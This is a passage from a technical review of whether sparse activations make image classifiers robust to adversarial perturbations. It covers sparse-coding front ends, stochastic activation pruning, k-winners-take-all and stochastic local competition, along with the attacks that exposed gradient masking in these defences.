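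Suppose a layer has 64 channels and a unit in the next layer gives each of them a weight of +1/8 or −1/8. At one location, six channels have activations near 1 and the other 58 are weak. If the attacker could move all 64 activations by 0.041 in the harmful direction, the unit's output would change by 64 × 0.125 × 0.041, or about 0.33. Setting the weak activations to zero leaves only six channels that can carry the perturbation, which lowers the maximum change to 0.03, about a tenth as much. The actual reduction is smaller, because all 64 filters take the same 27 inputs and the attacker can't push every activation to its limit at once. If the filters are unrelated, the reduction is closer to threefold.

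Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, analysed a processing step, or front end, placed before a linear classifier with $N$ inputs and randomly drawn weights. They assumed that $K$ patterns from a known set describe each image exactly. The front end keeps the $K$ largest pattern coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This reduces the perturbation's effect to about $K/N$ of its original size if the attacker ignores the front end. An attacker who knows about the front end can increase that effect, but only by a factor that grows slowly with $N$, provided that each pattern is compact. They recommended keeping 1% to 5% of the coefficients.

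In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*, Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2024) write that perturbations can "ride on top of" positive activations with ReLU, because the function passes every change straight through. Thresholding, by contrast, leaves fewer dimensions through which a perturbation can pass.

### What happens near the threshold

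Suppose a layer zeroes every activation below 0.48 and passes the others unchanged. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the attacker can lower an activation of 0.50 by 0.041 to 0.459, and the layer's output then falls from 0.50 to zero. A ReLU would have output 0.459. The threshold makes the change in output about twelve times as large, and the attacker needs only about half the budget to cause it. The attacker can also raise an activation of 0.45 to 0.491, which changes the layer's output from zero to 0.491.

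Only activations between about 0.44 and 0.52 are exposed to this. But a layer with 64 channels and 32 by 32 locations has 65,536 activations, so if just 1% of them lie in that band, the attacker has some 650 switches to choose from. (Neighbouring patches share pixels, so the attacker can't flip all of them freely.)

Subtracting the threshold from every activation that exceeds it avoids the jump. Sparse coding with the penalty $|a|$ behaves this way, and would turn 0.50 into 0.02. However, changes to activations that stay above the threshold still pass through in full. Keeping a fixed number of the largest activations, as k-WTA does, brings the jump back. The cut-off is then another unit's activation, so the attacker can lower one unit's activation while raising the other's, which closes a gap of up to 0.082 in the example.

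Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that an attack can't change which coefficients are kept if the smallest kept coefficient exceeds $2\varepsilon\max_k\|\psi_k\|_1$, where $\psi_k$ are the patterns. The factor of 2 is needed because an attacker can lower one coefficient while raising another. The proof assumes that the discarded coefficients are exactly zero before the attack. In real images they usually aren't, so the guarantee requires a gap of that size between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one.

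In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) replaced exact sparsity with a measurable gap. Their model computes a full sparse code of the image and feeds it to a linear classifier. A pattern enters the code when its match with the part of the image not yet explained reaches $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. The encoder gap is the margin by which all but $s$ of the patterns fall short of $\lambda$. They proved that, for ℓ2 perturbations of length up to $\nu$, robustness on a large enough training set carries over to new images if the gap exceeds $2\nu$ on every training image. They found positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising $\lambda$ can widen the gap but may increase the training error.

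The hypothesis therefore requires more than sparse activations. On typical images, a wide gap must separate the activations that are kept from those that are removed, and the kept activations must identify the class. Later layers must also not amplify the remaining effects of the perturbation, including the occasional unit that switches on or off.

### Sparse weights and activations in ordinary networks

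Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, were among the first to test the link between sparsity and robustness directly. They began with a linear classifier for two equally common classes and derived

$$r_\infty\le\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\|w\|_1},\qquad r_2=\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}$$

Here $r_\infty$ is the accuracy under the best ℓ∞ attack, and $r_2$ is the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. The clean accuracy is $t$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. Sparse weights tend to have a small ℓ1 norm, which raises the upper bound on $r_\infty$, but a sparse classifier may not reach that bound. The formula for $r_2$ gives sparse weights no such advantage.

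In ReLU networks, an upper limit on the output's sensitivity to the input provably falls, on average, as more randomly chosen weights become zero. This result is weaker than it sounds. In the proof, a layer's units contribute a factor of 1 if any of them is on and 0 if all are off, so the limit falls because random deletion might turn off a whole layer, which would leave the network useless.

Guo and colleagues took two small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of each network's weights and retrained it. Robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell. To test sparse activations, they trained the two MNIST networks, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5, with an ℓ1 penalty on the layers' outputs.

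| Network | Zero activations before the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fast gradient sign | Average ℓ2 distance found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Moderate sparsity made both networks more robust, but extreme sparsity left them less robust than before. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a designer who measured only that would miss the decline. The best level of sparsity also differed greatly between the networks. The first had lost all its gains at 95% zeros, while the second did best at 97.5%.

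These gains are modest, and the attacks were weak by later standards. Guo and colleagues didn't run PGD or design an attack for sparse networks. Whether a sparse network was more robust could also depend on the attack. In their tests, a LeNet-300-100 with 98% of its weights removed by other software was more accurate than the full version under fast gradient sign (38.2% against 26.6%), but DeepFool fooled it with smaller perturbations (1.11 against 1.39).

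### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, removed weak activations at random. They viewed defence as a game in which an unpredictable player does best. Their method, SAP, works on a network that has already finished training. In each layer, it gives activation $h_j$ the probability

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

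and draws $r$ times from the layer with these probabilities, so it can draw the same unit more than once. Units that it never draws become zero. It divides each survivor by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, its chance of being drawn at least once, which keeps the average output equal to the original activation. The formula for $p_j$ is divisive normalisation with an exponent of 1 and no constant, so a strong activation lowers the survival chances of all the others.

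Suppose a layer has four activations, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP draws four times. The strongest has $p = 0.4$ and survives with probability $1-0.6^4 = 0.87$. The weakest has $p = 0.1$ and survives with probability 0.34. If the weakest survives, SAP scales it up from 1 to 2.9.

Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, with as many draws as each layer has units, and averaged the predictions over several runs. They then ran an iterative attack, estimating each gradient from ten random draws. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

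| ℓ∞ budget | Network without SAP | SAP, attacked with its own gradients | SAP, perturbations made for the network without SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

Perturbations made for a different network did more damage to stochastic activation pruning (SAP) than those made for SAP itself, which is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random network. They also tried dropout, which deletes units with equal probability, random noise in weights or activations, and the removal of small weights by a fixed rule, but none of these helped much. They did not explain why SAP worked when the other random methods didn't.

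Within months, Athalye and colleagues reported that stochastic activation pruning didn't work as a defence. They averaged ten gradients per attack step and fixed a numerical fault caused by division by near-zero probabilities of keeping an activation. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255.

That attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defence written by Nicholas Carlini, who published a correction with Guneet Dhillon (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*). Carlini had left out the averaging of predictions over several runs. To restore the clean accuracy of about 83%, he had doubled the number of draws, which weakened the defence. The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version that averaged 100 runs. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced the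 attacker's chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images.

However, perturbations made for the network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, so that network could supply useful gradients. Dhillon and Carlini ran SAP normally on the forward pass and omitted it on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a perturbation size of 0.031, which confirmed the original verdict even though the earlier evidence for it was wrong.

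SAP's failure counts against only one version of the hypothesis, because its network was trained with all activations present. That training did not encourage a wide gap between strong and weak activations. A fairer test would build the sparse code first and then train the rest of the network on it.

### A sparse code in front of the classifier

Upamanyu Madhow's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which had also produced the 2018 front end, built such a system in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020). The group first used sparse coding to learn a dictionary of 500 patterns from clean CIFAR-10 images. Each pattern has unit norm and covers 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers. On sample patches, most first-layer activations of an ordinary network clustered around zero, while the dictionary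 gave large values for a small fraction of its patterns, as the hypothesis requires.

The encoder then processes an image as follows.

1. Cut the image into overlapping patches, two pixels apart, in a grid of 15 by 15.
2. Multiply each patch by all 500 patterns, which gives 500 coefficients per patch.
3. Keep the 50 coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
4. Delete each survivor with a probability of 95%, during testing as well as training. On average, 2.5 remain.
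5. Set a coefficient to zero if its absolute value is below $3\varepsilon\|d\|_1$, where $d$ is its pattern. Otherwise, keep only its sign, multiplied by $\|d\|_1$.

A small network called the decoder turns the encoder's output back into an array the size of the image, and a standard 32-layer classifier labels it. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder and classifier together on clean images and averaged the predictions over ten random runs of the encoder.

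Step 5 sets its threshold from the bound on a filter's response. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and with 48 inputs, the attacker can move a coefficient by at most 0.217, so the threshold is at most 0.65. For a pattern with the largest possible ℓ1 norm, which reaches both limits, turning a positive survivor into a negative one would take a change of at least 1.30, six times what the attacker can achieve. For the same pattern, a coefficient above 0.87 can't fall below the threshold, and one below 0.43 can't rise above it. Keeping only the sign also removes any change the attacker makes to a survivor's size, but it means that every coefficient that crosses the threshold causes a full-sized jump. The attacker can also push coefficients into or out of the top 50. The random deletion in step 4 was meant to make the classifier tolerate such losses.

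Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the system with 20-step PGD, averaging gradients over 40 random draws and replacing the threshold with a smooth function on the backward pass. They also devised a transfer attack. It uses a second network with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reconstruct the image, and the perturbations made for this network go to the real one. To see what each part of the encoder contributed, they removed one at a time and retrained. The accuracies at 8/255, in per cent, were:

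| Encoder | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.1 | 61.3 | 39.5 |
| Without threshold and sign (step 5) | 81.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Without random deletion (step 4) | 76.9 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Without selection of the top 50 (step 3) | 65.7 | 23.4 | 30.0 |

The white-box results greatly overstate the robustness. Without random deletion, the white-box attack barely changed the accuracy, while the transfer attack more than halved it. The threshold and sign step appears to add 23 points under the white-box attack but adds less than two under the transfer attack, so most of its apparent benefit was gradient masking. Selecting the largest coefficients matters more, since removing that step lowered the worst result from 39.5% to 23.4%, although clean accuracy also fell by 14 points.

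Keeping only the largest activations helped little without the rest of the design. A network that kept the 50 largest of 500 channels, but learned its filters through ordinary training, had 91.3% clean accuracy and 0.06% under the white-box attack. Randomness was not necessary, since an encoder that kept only the largest coefficient, with no random deletion, scored 39.4% under the transfer attack.

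Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially trained the same classifier and measured 42.1% robust accuracy. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, reached 45.8%. The front end was slightly worse on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 65.5% at 8/255, against 53.3% for adversarial training and 59.5% for TRADES. Bakiskan and colleagues suggested that the small training set of 9,469 images may have hurt adversarial training on Imagenette.

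### The version without randomness

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, dropped the random deletion and kept the 15 largest coefficients per patch. They also strengthened the attack. On the backward pass they let gradients flow through the 30 largest coefficients, so that the attacker could see which losers were close to winning, and they restarted PGD from 100 random points. The accuracies, in per cent, with the lower of two ℓ∞ results in each row, were:

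| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 79.4 | 42.0 | 52.1 | 20.0 |
| TRADES (ℓ∞) | 75.2 | 42.9 | 51.4 | 21.2 |
| Sparse coding front end | 85.5 | 37.3 | 60.5 | 47.1 |

The front end has higher clean accuracy than the two adversarially trained networks and does better under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that any attack, whatever its norm, has to work by switching entries of the code on or off. Adversarial training had prepared the other two networks only for ℓ∞ perturbations.

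The comparison assumes that the attack works equally well on all four networks, which is doubtful. Before the change to the backward pass, the front end's ℓ∞ accuracy was 46.9% with ten restarts and 38.4% with 100. A single run of 1,000 steps left it at 57.1%. The attack's success depended more on where it started than on how long it ran, as expected on a loss surface with many flat steps. With adversarial training, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts all led to similar losses. The white-box accuracy of the encoder that keeps a single coefficient was 65.8% with one restart in the 2020 tests and 34.9% with 100 in 2021. More restarts or a better attack might lower the figures in the table further.

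The front end's most impressive results came from black-box attacks, but these results are the least reliable. The Boundary Attack needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 3.04, compared with 0.88 for adversarial training. But the white-box attack succeeded on more than half of the images that the front end had classified correctly, using ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, which have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the Boundary Attack was evidently missing shorter perturbations. Another black-box attack, which estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on only 7% of images because changing a single pixel rarely alters the sparse code. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledged that this result shows only that the attack doesn't suit their defence.

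They also proposed applying the same ideas in intermediate layers, so that no single step has to remove the whole perturbation. The group pursued this idea in its 2022 Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network.

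## Winner-take-all activations and the attack that defeated them, 2019 to 2021

The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) replaces each ReLU with a function that keeps the layer's $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Units therefore compete in every layer, whereas patterns in a sparse-coding front end compete only once, before the classifier. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed k-WTA in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* as a defence that needs no other change to a network. They wanted to deprive the attacker of a usable gradient, while the sparse-coding designers had argued that a few strong activations are hard to corrupt. However, small perturbations can still fool a network that lacks usable gradients.

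### Keeping the k largest

For a layer with activations $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the function is

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Layers differ in size, so the designer fixes a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ and sets $k=\lfloor\gamma N\rfloor$ in each one. In a convolutional layer, $N$ counts every channel at every location. With $\gamma=0.1$, a layer with 64 channels and 32 by 32 locations keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 activations. A patch of the image that produces only weak activations can lose all of them if other patches produce stronger ones. Xiao and colleagues found that selecting the $k$ largest activations across the whole layer worked better than selecting them separately in each channel.

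If a layer has six activations, (1.40, 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.10, −0.30), and $\gamma=0.5$, then $k=3$ and the output is (1.40, 0.90, 0.52, 0, 0, 0). If an attacker lowers the third activation by 0.02 and raises the fourth by 0.02, the two swap places in the ranking and the output becomes (1.40, 0.90, 0, 0.52, 0, 0). If a unit in the next layer gives the third input a weight of +1 and the fourth a weight of −1, their joint contribution falls from 0.52 to −0.52. With a ReLU, it would fall from 0.02 to −0.02, a change 26 times smaller.

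The jump doesn't shrink when the attacker takes smaller steps. At the moment of the swap both activations have the same value $y^*$, and the input to the next layer changes at once by

$$(W_j-W_i)\,y^*$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights that carry the loser's output and $W_j$ those that carry the new winner's. This makes the function discontinuous. A ReLU has a kink at zero, but its output never jumps. A smaller $\gamma$ raises the cut-off $y^*$, so it makes the jumps larger.

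Xiao and colleagues wanted as many such swaps as possible, whereas designers of sparse codes had regarded them as a weakness and looked for a wide gap around the cut-off to make them rare.

### What the theorem on dense discontinuities says

As long as the set of winners in every layer stays the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of its input. Across all inputs it is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, but its output jumps between pieces. Whether these jumps hinder an attacker depends on how small the pieces are.

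Xiao and colleagues analysed one layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ units, random weights and zero biases, roughly as a network is before training. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number leaves the ranking of the units unchanged, so the theorem considers only $d$, the part of a change that is perpendicular to the input $x$. It says that if

$$l\;\ge\;C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

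for some constant $C$, then with overwhelming probability every input with $d^2/\|x\|_2^2\ge\beta$ has a different set of winners from $x$.

The proof relies on a wide layer having many units just above the cut-off and many just below it. Moving the input sideways adds a random shift to each unit's activation, so at least one unit just above the cut-off will almost certainly drop below it, and at least one just below will rise above it. If the layer is twice as wide, $\beta$ can be roughly half as large, and the distance needed to change the winners falls by about 30%.

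The theorem doesn't determine how small the pieces are in a real network. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, $\beta\approx0.0035$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $C=1$, the condition would require more than a hundred million units. Xiao and colleagues' spiky loss plots for trained networks are better evidence that the pieces are small in practice.

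A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns the set of winners, not the label. Gopalakrishnan, Sulam and their colleagues gave conditions under which a perturbation can't change which coefficients survive, whereas this theorem gives conditions under which nearly every perturbation does, and it offers no reason to expect the classifier's answer to stay the same. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this, and asked for a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated".

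Xiao and colleagues knew that Athalye and colleagues had already broken several defences that hid their gradients. They argued that k-WTA was different because it leaves the gradient undefined at densely spread points rather than hiding it. They knew of no smooth function that could replace k-WTA on the backward pass. They added that even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and its errors would accumulate.

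The jumps meant to stop an attacker need not stop training, even though attackers and training both follow gradients. A second theorem shows that in a sufficiently wide layer, any two training images that point in different directions share no winners, so training can adjust the weights for one without disturbing the other. In practice the sets of winners overlap a little. The training loss also adds up many images, so a jump in the loss of one barely changes the total. The attack that later broke k-WTA smoothed out the jumps in much the same way, by averaging over perturbations instead of images.

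### The designers' own tests

Training converged slowly when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less. For ordinary training at $\gamma=0.1$, Xiao and colleagues therefore started at 0.2 and, after 50 passes through the data, lowered $\gamma$ by 0.005 every two passes. They tested a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They attacked it with 40-step PGD, PGD with momentum, DeepFool, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and robust accuracy is the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

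| Training | Clean, ReLU | Clean, k-WTA (γ = 0.1) | Robust, ReLU | Robust, k-WTA (γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 | 78.9 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| Free adversarial training, a faster variant | 82.6 | 78.4 | 41.6 | 49.1 |

k-WTA cost three to five points of clean accuracy and appeared to add between five and thirteen points of robust accuracy. The gains looked larger on other data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 42.7% to 56.9% at a budget of 0.047. On MNIST, with ordinary training and a budget of 0.3, it rose from 0% to 62.2%.

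Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 increased as the ratio $\gamma$ fell towards 0.1, but below that it dropped sharply, along with clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues saw two opposing effects, because a lower ratio makes the jumps larger but also spaces them farther apart.

They checked for one of the warning signs of gradient masking, a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one. They trained a second copy of each k-WTA network and transferred perturbations from it, which they regarded as the strongest black-box attack available. Accuracy under this attack was 71.2% with ordinary training and 67.2% with adversarial training, far higher than under the white-box attacks, so the warning sign was absent.

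Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design but different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer test therefore can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, let alone 13%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the test did not consider an attacker who has the whole training set and can query the network. Xiao and colleagues had not run any attack that uses the target network's own scores or decisions, and those are the attacks to try first when gradients are unreliable.

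The evaluation also had smaller problems. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and without restarts, which often lower accuracy by ten points or more. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimise the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, so they are a poor test of robustness within an ℓ∞ budget. A plot of accuracy against budget would have made gradient masking easier to spot, but none was included.

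### Why ordinary gradient steps failed

Tramèr and colleagues took the released ResNet-18 models with $\gamma=0.1$, the setting with the best reported results, and attacked them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They give the claimed robust accuracies as 13.1% for ordinary training and 50.0% for adversarial training. (The second figure is 50.7% in Xiao and colleagues' own table.)

They began with plain PGD, using 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted how far the correct class's logit led the next highest one as they moved the input in a random direction, by at most 0.1%. The lead stayed roughly constant over short stretches and jumped to a new value between them.

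The gradient at a point gives the slope of the current plateau but not the height of the next. Xiao and colleagues' PGD used a step size of 0.003, or 0.3% of the pixel range, which is three times the width of that plot. Each step therefore crossed several edges and ended on a plateau that the gradient did not describe.

Suppose the loss is shaped like a staircase along some direction, jumping up by 0.1 at every 0.001 of movement, with each tread sloping very slightly downwards. The gradient at every point on a tread points backwards, even though the loss rises by about 3 over a distance of 0.03. To detect that rise, the attacker has to compare points that are far apart.

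Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the jaggedness could even weaken the defence, because large swings in the logits might create adversarial examples in regions where an ordinary network would be confident and correct.

### Averaging over 20,000 perturbations

The successful attack replaced the gradient at a single point with an estimate over a neighbourhood. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues drew random perturbations $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, as wide as the budget itself. They used each one with both signs, which made $M=20{,}000$ points in all. Up to a constant factor, their formula for the direction of the step is

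$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,y)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,y)\Big]$$

After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

There is some confusion about what the attack computed. The formula averages gradients, which takes white-box access, and *Beware the Black-Box* describes the attack that way. But Tramèr and colleagues' text calls it a black-box attack, and their stated plan was to estimate the gradient from differences in the loss. The usual estimator of that kind is

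$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j,y)-L(x-\delta_j,y)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a smooth loss, both formulas estimate the same thing, the slope of the loss after blurring it with the noise. They differ when the loss has jumps. On the staircase, an average of gradients registers only the treads, while the differences also register the risers. The second version should therefore suit k-WTA better, and it needs nothing but the network's scores.

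Both versions of the attack evaluate the network two million times per image, compared with 40 times for the original PGD test. That much computation is a practical obstacle for some attackers, but it doesn't make the classifier robust.

The result for adversarial training is the more damaging of the two. Adversarial training gives real protection without k-WTA; Croce and Hein measured 44.0% accuracy at 8/255 for Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack. Adding k-WTA removed that protection, probably because it masked the gradients used in training as well as those used by the attacker. Adversarial training depends on its own attack, here PGD with eight steps, which seldom finds the worst perturbations on a jagged loss surface, so the network learns to resist only the weak ones it has seen.

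This is unusually clear evidence that sparse activations alone don't make a network robust. Nine in ten activations were zero after every k-WTA step, yet the network had no robustness. The experiment doesn't rule out designs that keep a wide margin around the cut-off, since k-WTA's designers had aimed for a narrow one.

### AutoAttack on a different k-WTA network

Croce and Hein also tested k-WTA and measured a robust accuracy of 18.50%, sometimes rounded to 19%. This result is easy to confuse with those of Tramèr and colleagues, but it is for a different model, the released DenseNet-121, at a budget of 0.031. Croce and Hein list the model's reported robust accuracy as 52.4%, which matches Xiao and colleagues' result for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with $\gamma=0.1$.

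| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |

Targeted FAB failed on every image. Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy far more than the others. Xiao and colleagues had looked for this warning sign with transfer attacks and not found it.

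AutoAttack exposed the defence's weakness without any tuning, but its estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy was still too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and a single run, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half of AutoAttack's estimate.

### Winners drawn at random

Another line of work used local winner-take-all, in which units compete within small blocks instead of across a whole layer. Each block has two or more units, and only one passes on its activation. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues had used the idea in 2013 to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Xiao and colleagues tried it as a defence, with the largest activation in each block always winning, and found it weaker than k-WTA. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their best local version of ResNet-18 had 3.7% accuracy under attack.

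Alexos, Panousis and Chatzis (2020), in *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, made the contest random. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, developed the design further, citing evidence that the same stimulus can activate different neurons on different occasions. If a block has $U$ units with activations $h_1,\dots,h_U$, then

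$$P(\text{unit } u \text{ wins})=\frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{v=1}^{U}e^{h_v}}$$

The network draws one winner from these probabilities. The winner outputs $h_u$, which may be negative, and the others output zero.

With activations of 1.2 and 0.8, for instance, the first unit wins 60% of the time and the second 40%. If an attacker moves both to 1.0, the odds become even. Under the fixed rule, the first unit's output would drop from 1.0 to zero as soon as the second overtook it. Under the random rule, each draw still gives either the unit's full activation or zero, but the average output changes gradually. An attacker who averages over enough draws therefore has a smooth function to optimise.

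In convolutional layers, whole channels compete. The network sums each channel's activations over all locations and applies the formula to the totals, and this summing magnifies small differences. On a 32-by-32 map, a channel whose average activation is 0.01 higher than its only rival's has a total about 10 higher, and it loses only about one in 28,000 draws. In large layers, the random rule may therefore behave much like the fixed one.

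The network also switches connections on and off at random. Each connection from an input to a block has its own switch, except in convolutional layers, where each block has one. Training learns the probability that each switch is on, using an Indian buffet process prior, which favours few active connections. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the random choices so that gradients can pass through them. At test time, the network makes five sets of draws and averages the resulting logits.

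### How much the randomness contributes

Panousis and colleagues ran PGD with 500 steps on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, and with 200 steps on CIFAR-10, at 0.031. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the blind-spot attack, which applies Carlini–Wagner to an image whose pixel values it has first multiplied by 0.8. A fourth test fed the network random pixels and checked that it wasn't confident about them. For the networks with a softmax output and blocks of two, the accuracies in per cent were:

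| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.2 | 8.2 | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| Largest unit always wins | 99.3 | 30.2 | – | – |
| Largest unit always wins, random switches | 99.4 | 89.0 | – | – |
| Random winners | 99.2 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 80.4 |
| Random winners, random switches | 99.2 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 81.4 |

On MNIST, competition without randomness raised accuracy under PGD by 22 points. Choosing the winners at random or adding random switches raised it by about another 60. The switches helped almost as much as the random winners, though they have nothing to do with competition. In an ensemble that Panousis and colleagues also tested, competition without randomness scored 30.3%, below ReLU's 38.2%, but adding random switches raised its score to 86.0%. So most of the measured benefit comes from the noise. Training with noise may make a network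 somewhat more robust, but noise also makes gradients less reliable for an attacker who doesn't average over it.

Panousis and colleagues do not describe such averaging in their main text, and neither do Alexos and colleagues in theirs. An attack on the complete classifier would average over the network's own five sets of draws. But Bakiskan and colleagues used 40 draws per step against their random encoder, and Dhillon and Carlini's correct version of stochastic activation pruning averaged 100.

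Several results also suggest that the attack was weak. The undefended ReLU network kept 7.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200 steps of PGD, whereas 40 steps had reduced Xiao and colleagues' undefended network to 0.0%. On MNIST, an undefended network kept 54% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The random network lost only 5.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. No model that Croce and Hein tested at a nearly identical perturbation budget had more than 59.5% accuracy under attack, and the best of those relied on adversarial training with extra data. One of Alexos and colleagues' ensembles had the same accuracy, 84.6%, on clean CIFAR-10 images and under PGD.

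The test procedure came from work by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, whose defence assigns each class a string of bits and picks the class whose string is closest to the output. Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence in the same paper in which they broke k-WTA. The defence's code took the logarithm of an exponential, which changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence. Passing the same tests was therefore weak evidence that a new design was robust.

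Panousis and colleagues offered three further observations in support of theirs.

- During a PGD attack on a sample image, the logits of the ReLU network shifted steadily towards a wrong class, while those of the random network wavered and barely moved. They concluded that the attacker "is completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information".
- In blocks of two, units won about equally often on clean and attacked images. Panousis and colleagues took this to mean that the blocks encode patterns that PGD can't disturb.
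- The average distance to the decision boundary was larger than in a ReLU network, as measured by a version of DeepFool.

Gradient masking would also produce all three results. An attack that can't find a useful direction will leave the logits and the winners unchanged, and DeepFool follows gradients, so it overestimates the distance to the decision boundary when those gradients are misleading.

Larger blocks did badly. With four units per block, one CIFAR-10 network had only 51.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.0% under PGD. Panousis and colleagues suggested that the layers were too small, since only four of 16 units remained active.

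They also combined the design with adversarial training based on the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10 this gave 83.0% clean accuracy and 82.5% under 20-step PGD, compared with 78.0% and 20.0% for a ReLU network trained the same way. A loss of half a percentage point under attack is hard to believe, especially since Mądry and colleagues had found that training against this one-step method can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis switched to adversarial training with PGD and reported state-of-the-art robustness to white-box and black-box attacks.

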